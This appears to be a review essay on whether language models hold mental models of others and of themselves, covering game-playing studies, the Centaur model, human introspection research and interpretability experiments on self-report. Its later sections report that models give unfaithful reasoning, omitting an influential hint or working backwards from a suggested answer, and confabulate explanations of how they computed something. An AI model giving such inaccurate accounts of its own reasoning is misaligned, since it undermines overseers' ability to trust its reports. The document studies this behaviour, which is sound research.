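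Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could explain a model's responses to 16 different prompts about the same case. Some of their cases came from Werewolf, a party game in which one player secretly has the role of a werewolf. The model read what had happened in a game and estimated how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf. Other prompts asked for decisions under different conditions:

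- The model should act if the probability is above one third.
- Missing the werewolf costs twice as much as a false accusation.
- A bet wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise.

If the model puts the probability at 0.4, it should act in the first two cases and accept the bet in the third, which has an expected gain of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.

The researchers used some of a model's responses to infer its degree of belief, then used that number to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

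These results may differ from those of Okcu's and Sobotka's teams partly because the models differ, and partly because a single decision is easier than a maze or a long game. The results concern a model's own beliefs, not its beliefs about what others believe, but researchers could apply the same method to questions about Sally. They could ask where she will look, how much she would bet that the marble is in the basket and how surprised she would be to find the basket empty, then test whether one degree of belief explains all the answers.

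### Inconsistent people and consistent imitators

Smolin and Wilder point out that people also change their decisions when someone rewords a problem, act against their stated beliefs and break the rules of probability. Someone who says that an event is 60% likely may refuse a favourable bet on it, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. As with Ullman's altered stories, researchers need to know how often people fail the same test.

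*EnactToM* (2026), a set of tasks for agents that have to cooperate, found that several models did much better on questions about mental states than on tasks that required them to use the answers. It compares this with evidence that people have both a fast way and a slower, deliberate way of tracking others' beliefs. The parallel is loose because the fast system in people may guide behaviour before they can explain what someone believes, whereas these models could give the explanation but did not act on it.

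A mental model also doesn't have to be general. A network could represent people's beliefs and desires separately for food and for films, and apply slightly different rules to each. It would still be using mental models, though not the unified theory that Muchovej and colleagues were looking for. They consider this possibility and point out that each narrow model should at least be consistent in both directions within its own world. GPT-4o's failures on the two-way test are therefore better evidence against mental models than the low correlations between worlds, although it's unclear how high a perfectly consistent system could have scored.

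Consistency doesn't prove that a system has a mental model either. People write both that a guest who dislikes apples walked past them and that a guest who walked past the apples must dislike them. Because writers share a similar understanding of minds, their text is largely consistent whether they predict actions from preferences or infer preferences from actions, and a system that reproduces that text well will be consistent too. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

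Researchers could make this explanation less likely by changing the causes of an action in the prompt. Suppose the basket is now beside Jason, so that he opens it with probability 0.5 if he likes both fruits. The probability is still 0.9 if he dislikes apples, as in the earlier example. If he opens the basket, the consistent probability that he dislikes apples therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.9 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.64. That adjustment would not follow from a learned association between walking past apples and disliking them.

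An unfamiliar custom would be a harder test. Suppose Jason lives in a town where guests must open the container they like less, but only if they think their host is watching. A model would have to reverse both its predictions and its inferences when Jason believes the host is watching, but not otherwise. Existing text is unlikely to contain the answers, and a model that always reversed its answers would fail.

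## What patterns of choices reveal about the process behind them

A long series of choices can reveal more than a few separate answers, because it shows how each choice depends on what happened before. Psychologists use such series to infer how people learn and decide. They write each candidate process as an equation that assigns a probability to each possible next choice, then check which equation gave the highest probabilities to the choices people made. The method needs only a record of choices, so it also works on a language model whose developer has not released the network.

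### Three ways to play one game

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to two games. In one, the inspection game, an employee decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects, and by shirking if not. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices.

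The researchers compared three ways in which a player could learn.

1. *Learning from payoffs.* The player keeps a value for each action and ignores the employer. After each round, the value of the chosen action moves towards the payoff it brought:

   new value = old value + η × (payoff − old value)

2. *Predicting the opponent.* The player estimates the probability p that the employer will not inspect, and tends to work when p is below one half. Here *o* is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 otherwise:

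   new p = old p + η × (o − old p)

3. *Predicting how the opponent reacts.* The player also allows for the employer's response to the player's own choices. Here *a* is 1 if the player worked and 0 otherwise, and *e* is the probability of work that the player thinks the employer expected:

   new p = old p + η × (o − old p) + κ × (a − e)

The number η sets how fast the player learns, and κ sets how much the player allows for the employer's reaction. If κ is zero, the third process is the same as the second.

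Choices can distinguish these processes. In an invented example, payoffs range from 0 to 1, the learning rates η and κ are both 0.3, and the employer catches the player shirking. A player who learns from payoffs lowers the value of shirking from 0.8 to 0.56 and will probably shirk again if working has a value of only 0.2. A player who predicts the opponent lowers p, the estimated probability that the employer won't inspect, from 0.6 to 0.42 and will probably work.

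In the second situation, the player works and the employer inspects. Working has just paid off, so a player who learns from payoffs will favour it. So will a player who predicts the employer, because p falls from 0.4 to 0.28. But suppose the employer had thought there was only a 10% chance that the player would work. A player who allows for the employer's reaction adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27 to p, bringing it to 0.55, and will probably shirk.

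People don't always take the option that looks better, so a further formula turns p into a probability of working. With a moderate amount of randomness, the player in the second situation has a 21% probability of shirking under the second process and 57% under the third. If the player shirks, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7 in favour of the third process. Ten choices with that ratio would give a combined ratio of more than 20,000 to 1.

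Software estimates a player's η and κ by searching for the values that best fit the recorded choices. An equation with more adjustable numbers can fit chance variation in the data as well as real patterns, so researchers test it on choices they left out of the fitting, or lower its score for each extra number.

Musslick (2025) points out that a model may predict a participant's next response well from past responses, yet fail to generate plausible behaviour by itself. For example, the rule "tomorrow's weather will be like today's" is often right, but running it forwards from a sunny day would produce endless sunshine. Sohail and colleagues therefore also ran each winning equation by itself to see whether it produced choices like those they had recorded.

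### The inspection game

The study included 251 people and 2,099 language model runs across both games. In some runs of the inspection game, three models were asked to predict the employer's move before choosing. GPT-5 was not asked to do this because OpenAI had already trained it to reason before it answers.

| Player | Average payoff, from 0 to 1 | Best-fitting process |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | Predicting how the opponent reacts |
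| GPT-5 | 0.533 | Predicting how the opponent reacts |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | Learning from payoffs |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.556 | Predicting how the opponent reacts |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | Learning from payoffs |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.502 | Predicting the opponent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.284 | None better than a fixed probability of working |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 0.448 | Predicting how the opponent reacts |

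GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, earned about as much as people. All the others earned significantly less.

Asking the models to predict the employer's moves raised every model's payoff and changed which process fitted best. But this is weak evidence that the models would think about an opponent without being asked, because the request adds the step that the second and third processes describe. The gain also didn't depend on good predictions. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse. The models may have gained mainly by becoming less predictable. Without the request, DeepSeek changed its choice in only 0.4% of rounds, so the employer could easily learn to inspect it. With the request, DeepSeek changed its choice in 39% of rounds.

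DeepSeek's results also show the main limit of the method, which is that it can only identify the best of the processes the researchers compared. An equation for learning from payoffs predicted DeepSeek's choices better than the other candidates did. But when the researchers ran the equation by itself, the simulated choices were to work in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers didn't test the rule "repeat your last choice", which would have predicted more than 99% of DeepSeek's choices.

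The winning process for GPT-5 did better on this check. It matched GPT-5's work rate and earnings, but it switched choices in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%. For people, the winning process reproduced all three figures. People with a higher κ also switched more and earned more, as the equation implies. Runs of the same language model were nearly identical, so the researchers couldn't properly repeat this last check on the models, and fifty runs of one model are much weaker evidence than fifty people.

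Even a perfect fit for the third process would not show that a player attributes beliefs to the employer. The term κ × (a − e) describes a player who considers what the employer expected, but a player who had only noticed that inspections become rarer after rounds of work could make nearly the same choices. Lurz raised the same difficulty about chimpanzees, where a rule about observable events can replace the mental state in any explanation. The results support the conclusion that some models' choices took the opponent's reactions into account. This is weaker than Sohail and colleagues' conclusion that the models showed clear signs of "mentalizing", their word for inferring others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices.

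### Opponents of different depth

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z because models have biases about the usual names. Riemer and colleagues had tested models against a partner who always made the same move, but here the opponent was a program that reasoned at one of three levels. At level 0, it followed the frequencies of past moves. At level 1, it predicted a level-0 player's move and chose the winning reply, and at level 2 it did the same against a level-1 player. The best strategy is to reason exactly one level above the opponent.

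GPT-5 earned more than people against all three opponents, and its results improved as the opponents became more sophisticated. People's results got slightly worse, and DeepSeek's got much worse. DeepSeek's decline was less steep when it was asked to predict first, but its overall score didn't rise.

The process that best fitted the choices of both people and DeepSeek was one in which the player keeps revising an estimate of the opponent's level, although DeepSeek earned much less. The fitted depth of reasoning reached the maximum the equation allows for 80 of the 184 human players, but for fewer than 2% of the DeepSeek players. The same type of equation can therefore describe players who behave very differently, depending on the values of its adjustable numbers.

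The process that scored best for GPT-5 was similar to the one that scored best for people, but revises the estimate in a simpler way. GPT-5's choices were about equally probable under both processes, and the one that scored best for people scored lower here because of the penalty for having five adjustable numbers instead of three. This is weak evidence that GPT-5 and people reason about opponents in different ways.

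GPT-5's success is hard to explain by recall, since no text contains the right reply to each sequence of letters from an opponent that adapts. General-purpose pattern-finding remains a good explanation. Each prompt gave GPT-5 a list of the last ten rounds, which human players had to remember, and a player could work out the program's rule from that list without attributing beliefs to anyone.

### Telling people from models by how they choose

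In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and models that get the same score differ in their pattern of choices. They gave 30 short tasks, mostly classics of cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs of each model.

Each task produced one score and several "process features". In a gambling task with four decks of cards, the features include how often the player stays with a deck after a win, how often they leave it after a loss, and how much they explore early on. In memory tasks, the features include whether mistakes are more common in the middle of a list than at its ends.

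On 13 of the tasks, the scores of people and models did not differ significantly. For each task, the researchers trained a program to tell people from models, once from the score and once from the features. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen model run. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On those 13 tasks, the average AUC was 0.55 from scores and 0.88 from features.

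The comparison is somewhat uneven because the program had several features to work with but only one score. Still, an AUC of 0.88 means that people and models with similar scores made their choices in noticeably different ways. Some of the difference may come from the test format, since the models saw separate screenshots while people watched a continuous display.

The "process" in this study is still behaviour, observed in more detail. A reliable difference in behaviour between people and language models shows that something differs in how they produce it. This is evidence that they don't use the same computation on these tasks, but not that language models lack mental models, which need not work as ours do. None of the examples Rmus and colleagues describe requires a participant to work out what somebody else believes.

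A close match would be harder to interpret than a difference, because developers can train for it. When the researchers trained models directly on some of the features, the models' choices became much more like people's on the same task, but most of the improvement disappeared on other tasks. This is another example of the gaming problem, in which training a system on a sign makes that sign poor evidence of what it used to indicate.

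### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Centaur is the clearest case of a system built to reproduce human answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) converted 160 psychology experiments into text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a little further on this text to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions or results in between.

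The researchers left a tenth of the participants out of the training and tested Centaur on their choices. Calculated from the log-likelihoods in the paper, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that Centaur gave to a participant's actual choice was 64%, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur predicted better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

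Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. One was a version of the "two-step task" that used magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the usual version, a player chooses between two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%, and on arrival the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. Centaur had trained on the spaceship version but not the carpet version, where it gave people's choices a typical probability of 60%, compared with 54% for the specialised model.

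The two-step task can separate two kinds of learning. Suppose a ship makes one of its rare trips to a planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again. A player who takes the usual routes into account will take the other ship, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Some people play the first way, some play the second way, and many mix the two. When Centaur played by itself, with each of its choices fed back into the text, its runs covered the same range.

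Centaur was also tested on a study in which participants had to predict other players' moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players, but only 35% of the time about artificial players whose moves had matching statistics. People in the original study had shown the same pattern. Centaur might show it because it has a model of how people think, but a system that had only learned which guesses participants tend to make would show it too.

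Binz and colleagues call Centaur "the first foundation model of human cognition" and say the next step is to turn it into a unified theory. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the version published in *Nature* in 2025, likewise describes prediction across many settings as a first step towards such a theory.

### Whether Centaur explains anything

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is on a path to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory proposes mechanisms and so rules some results out. For example, no serious theory is compatible with people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that result as easily as the real one if its training data contained it. If its predictions failed, nobody would know which idea about the mind to give up.

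Tests outside the training data support this criticism. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually recall about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, but Centaur produces response times as text, so this figure doesn't measure its processing time.

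The original paper contains a partial answer to the charge that Centaur can't help to explain behaviour. Binz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. An earlier study had compared three strategies and concluded that people add up the ratings, weighted by reliability. A language model suggested a fourth strategy, choosing the product with more positive ratings and using the most reliable expert to break ties. This strategy fitted people's choices better than the other three, but Centaur fitted them much better still.

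The researchers therefore looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the fourth strategy had missed. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A strategy that blended the two rules, instead of using one only to break ties, fitted about as well as Centaur. Centaur's predictions had helped reveal that the fourth strategy was incomplete, although they did not explain the choices. The original winner had been compared with only two other strategies.

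### What a good fit to human choices shows

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to inferring that a model performs the same computations as people because it behaves like them. They call this mistake the "ascription fallacy". They point out that Centaur's close agreement with human choices is unsurprising, because it was trained to match them.

The objection also applies to Centaur's link with response times. People tend to take longer when they are less certain what to choose, and Binz and colleagues found that the uncertainty in Centaur's output for a choice helped predict how long people took over it. But Da Pelo and colleagues note that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities Centaur gives to the choices. If those probabilities are accurate, the link with response times follows, so it isn't independent evidence of a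 human-like process.

The researchers scored Centaur against four requirements drawn from theories of how people perform the two-step task. It met only one, keeping information available between the first choice and the result. They judged that it failed the other three because it doesn't adjust its parameters during the task, has no human-like limit on memory, and contains no explicit procedure for combining the routes with the value of each planet. The first two failures are real differences from people. The third is less certain because the researchers inferred it from the network's general design. Centaur may still have learned such a procedure, and they did not look for one in its internal activity.

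Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether language models could match Centaur without training on human choices. They gave five such models a document about the rewards in the two-step task. The best model assigned a typical probability of about 58% to people's choices, close to Centaur's 60%. But when the researchers removed the current round's reward from the document and retested two of the models, both fell almost to chance, which is 50%. The document may therefore have given the models information that participants didn't have when they chose. The researchers also had to estimate the probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, so they treat the comparison with Centaur as approximate. For these reasons, the experiment is weak evidence that Centaur's training on human choices was unnecessary.

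A comparison by Rmus and colleagues gives clearer evidence of what the training achieved. Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, one of the colleagues, had also worked on Centaur. On three tasks that they could present as text, Centaur's process features differed from people's by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. A program trained to detect models mistook 44% of Centaur's runs for people's, and at most 20% of the other models' runs. Training on human choices had therefore made both Centaur's choices and the pattern of those choices more human-like, though the pattern could still be distinguished from people's.

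### Taking part in an experiment or reading about one

In a second paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part in the experiments itself. On this view, Centaur performs one task 160 times with different stories, so its success doesn't show that it can do many different things.

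Orr and colleagues describe Centaur's situation accurately, but it doesn't follow that all 160 tasks are the same. They define a task partly by the procedure used to carry it out, and they describe Centaur's procedure only as processing the text and producing the next token. The network might carry out quite different computations for a memory experiment and a gambling one. Under a similarly general description, a person who reads instructions on a screen and presses keys would also be doing the same task in every experiment.

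Even if the objection is right that Centaur only predicts participants' choices, it could still be using mental models. A psychologist can also predict what a participant will do without taking part in the experiment, and this is easier for someone who keeps track of what the participant wants and has had a chance to learn. If Centaur keeps track of these things, it is using a mental model of the participant, even if we can learn nothing from it about how participants decide.

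*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur often continued to fit people's choices when researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading. The instructions tell participants what to aim for and how the task works, so they are the most direct evidence of what participants want and believe. A system that predicts equally well without them is probably extending the pattern of earlier choices rather than reasoning about participants' minds.

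This doesn't rule out a mental model, because a long record of choices also reveals what someone is trying to do. An observer who had watched a participant chase points for a hundred rounds would be right to ignore instructions to avoid points. The first few choices in each experiment are more informative, as they were with Povinelli's chimpanzees, because there is no pattern to extend yet.

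## Asking the model how it reached its answer

Researchers can also ask a language model directly why it answered "basket". It will usually reply that Sally did not see Anne move the marble, so she still believes it is where she left it. But this explanation is another answer to a prompt, and human text is full of explanations like it. A model that followed a story template could give it as easily as one that used a mental model, so the explanation hardly helps researchers tell which process produced the answer.

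People's explanations of their own answers can also copy what people generally say. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them questions such as to name a detergent, where the related answer was "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair doubled how often students gave the related answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

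In another study, 52 shoppers had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly everybody denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by observing how they made it. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which women read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, and asked the women how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed what the effects would be. Their guesses closely matched the women's answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were right about ratings of intelligence. On the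 other three ratings, the women's answers correlated with the true effects at only −0.31 to 0.14, and the guesses were no more accurate.

An accurate explanation is therefore not enough to show that someone has observed their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson required it to be more accurate than a guess by an observer who knows only the general situation. This standard is also useful for language models, because a model could learn to make such guesses from human text.

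People can sometimes report accurately how they made a choice. In five studies, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people how they had chosen between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and compared the replies with the process that best fitted their choices. They found that people described their own process more accurately than informed observers did. The stocking study may also be weaker evidence against such reports than it seems. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid seeming foolish, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study asked about the causes of a decision, not about the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she had compared the fabrics without knowing why the last one seemed better.

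### How Claude adds two numbers

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its internal activity. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and traced which internal components contributed to the answer.

1. One set of components estimated the size of the sum. It treated the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrived at a total near 92.
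2. At the same time, another set worked out the last digit. One component responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it activated others that represent a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results together gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it replied that it had used the steps children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers found no sign that Claude had used this method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic without writing out the steps.

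An intervention supports part of the internal account. The component for 6 and 9 also helps Claude predict the year in certain journal citations. When the researchers replaced it with a component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if Claude uses these components to add.

Other models may also add in ways that people would not describe. The interpretability company Goodfire found in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that Llama 3.1 8B adds using circular representations of numbers. It uses the same representations to work out that six months after August is February.

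Claude added correctly using a general method, but its explanation of how it did so was wrong. A false explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. People may be no better at explaining how they add, as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic pointed out to Scientific American. Whether a model's account of how it predicted Sally's search is muddled or reads like a textbook, it could have used either a mental model or a template.

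### Reports and working

Claude gave its explanation after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer may depend on this text, because it becomes part of the model's input. But the network may also have computed an answer before it started writing, in which case the reasoning is a report made after the fact. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it matches the process that produced the answer.

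Researchers can test this by asking the same question twice, once plainly and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Reasoning that leaves it out has omitted a cause, as the students did when they explained why they had thought of Tide. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues note in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that leading models can sometimes report correctly that they used a hint. A correct report doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is accurate, because the test covers only the hint.

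Anthropic examined Claude's internal activity during similar tasks. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched that activity, which included the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If the prompt also suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it. For example, if the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user has suggested that the answer is 4, a model can divide 4 by 5 and write that the cosine is 0.8. The written steps would look like an ordinary calculation. These individual cases show that unfaithful reasoning happens, but not how often.

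In the second test, a researcher stops the model partway through its reasoning and asks for an answer, or changes a step and lets the model continue. In the Sally and Anne story, the researcher might change "Sally did not see Anne move the marble" in the model's reasoning to "Sally saw Anne move the marble". If the model still answers "basket", its answer probably didn't depend on that sentence, although the model may have corrected the error using the story. If it now answers "box", its answer did depend on the sentence.

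SimpleToM tested an intervention like this by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own statement about what Mary knew back into the prompt. Claude then predicted her behaviour much better. When an answer depends on such a statement, the text serves part of the function of a mental model, though the statement could still come from a template.

### Training models with and without written reasoning

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have to write out their reasoning to do well on stories about beliefs. They used five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters) and 3,200 training questions from two sets of computer-generated stories, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. They trained two copies of each model, each in a different way.

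- *Reinforcement learning.* The model wrote its reasoning and then an answer. It gained one point for the right layout and two for the right answer, and lost as many for getting them wrong. The content of the reasoning earned nothing.
- *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model learned to reproduce the correct answers, without any reasoning to imitate.

The hardest test had 600 questions about beliefs four levels deep, such as where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The training questions went only three levels deep.

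| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7 billion, long-text version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

GPT-4o, a far larger model without this training, scored 46.2%.

Reinforcement learning made the three smaller models write much less. On the Hi-ToM benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The two smallest models often wrote the final answer or phrases from the prompt in the space meant for reasoning. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing long responses, and the long-text version generally kept track of what each character had done and knew.

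Models whose reasoning was rated higher did not always answer more questions correctly. GPT-4.1 rated the models' reasoning for coherence and accuracy from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3 got the highest rating, 0.83, but answered only 58.7% of the four-level questions correctly. The long-text Qwen model got 0.72 and answered 94.5% correctly.

The researchers also gave the long-text model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. It still reached 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence, so the earlier steps contained useful information. But the Qwen model itself may not have needed those steps, since the copy trained only on answers scored 93.7%.

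Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without explicitly simulating anyone's mental states. The results support this if "explicitly" means in writing, but a network could keep track of beliefs internally without writing about them. The regularity of the stories is a better reason to doubt that the models simulate mental states. In the tangerine story, Chloe is the first of the four named characters to leave the room, and the right answer is where the tangerine was when she left. A model could find this place with a rule that doesn't involve tracking beliefs about beliefs. The researchers did not test which method the trained models used. They found that training on answers alone reduced scores on a mathematics test almost to zero, perhaps because mathematics problems require written working and these stories don't.

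### Asking about a state that researchers created

Researchers can check a model's report about itself only if they know its internal state by some other means. In several experiments, they have calculated a label from a model's internal activity and had the model predict that label from examples. Success can look like introspection, the ability to observe one's own mental states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied much the same standard as Nisbett and Wilson by asking whether an outsider could predict the label as well as the model could.

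In one experiment, prompts contradicted facts that the model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Each prompt had a label that recorded, in three grades, how strongly the model's internal activity favoured the learned answer. Llama 3 70B predicted the label correctly 46% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. The classifier had many more examples to learn from, so this shows only that the words contain enough information to do the task. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that they still came from the model's activity but no longer matched the meaning of the text. Accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

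Researchers can avoid this problem by creating an internal state that can't be inferred from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a model's internal activity in response to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added the bread pattern to the model's activity during this exchange.

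The model succeeded only if it reported an injected thought before naming the concept. Without this rule, a model that merely tended to say "bread" would pass. A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), likewise does not count a reply as a success if the model denies detecting anything but mentions its usual thoughts about the word.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected thought in about 20% of trials, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. A false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce no false alarms in 100 trials. Even at 3%, a report would be about 7 times as likely with an injection as without one.

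Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. The model did not say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, as it should have if the injection just made it more likely to say yes. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought as a way to bring up bread, Lindsey used another prompt that invited it to talk about any concept if it had detected nothing. It still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials. It reported random patterns less often, in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were injected at a much higher strength. The results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection.

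In another experiment, the model behaved much like Nisbett and Wilson's students. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the bread pattern before the reply, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it invented a reason for saying it. Its claim depended on its earlier internal activity, but its explanation did not describe the real cause.

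### The dispute over what the models detect

Researchers elsewhere have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When only coherent replies are counted, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections and Llama up to 31.7%, depending on where in the network the injection was made. Neither model falsely reported an injection, but only 30 of Qwen's trials and 50 of Llama's had no injection.

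The models were much worse at identifying the concept. Qwen was correct at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". If Qwen had partly recognised the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the correct one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.

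Qwen also tended to agree with strange suggestions. With injections at one of the best settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often, so this tendency does not fully explain those reports. With injections at many other places in the network, it said that another model had received an injection as often as it said that it had received one itself, which makes its reports about itself there nearly worthless.

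Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a smaller Qwen model normally denied in writing that a concept had been injected, even though its internal activity contained a clear sign of detection. After the model read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document also made the model's guesses about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected more informative, raising them from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Random guesses would give 0 bits and perfect identification about 3.17. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model detects some of the content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting the pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model recognises anything.

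Singh and colleagues question whether models really detect injected thoughts. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama's accuracy was close to chance and it mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". The researchers conclude that the models may be responding to anything irregular.

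This is a strong objection to the claim that the models know someone has altered their internal activity, but it does not show that they cannot monitor their own states. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could correctly represent what it is thinking without knowing where the thought came from. The models they tested were also smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, whose internal activity outsiders cannot alter in this way. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence and separately name the concept injected while they read it, so they did not simply mistake the injection for text.

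Singh and colleagues also argue that reliable detection would not be enough. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its internal activity exceeded some level, and it would be right about its own state without representing that state as its own. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate such a representation. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that introspection is hard to define, and that some philosophers and psychologists think human introspection is an illusion.

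### Reports that human text could not supply

Injection experiments counter one form of the debunking argument. No human text indicates which pattern a researcher will add to a model on a particular trial, so a model that reliably reports the pattern cannot be repeating what people say. Training can also create facts about a model that are absent from human text. Plunkett and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models on examples of risky choices without calling the choices risky. The models later described themselves as risk-seeking.

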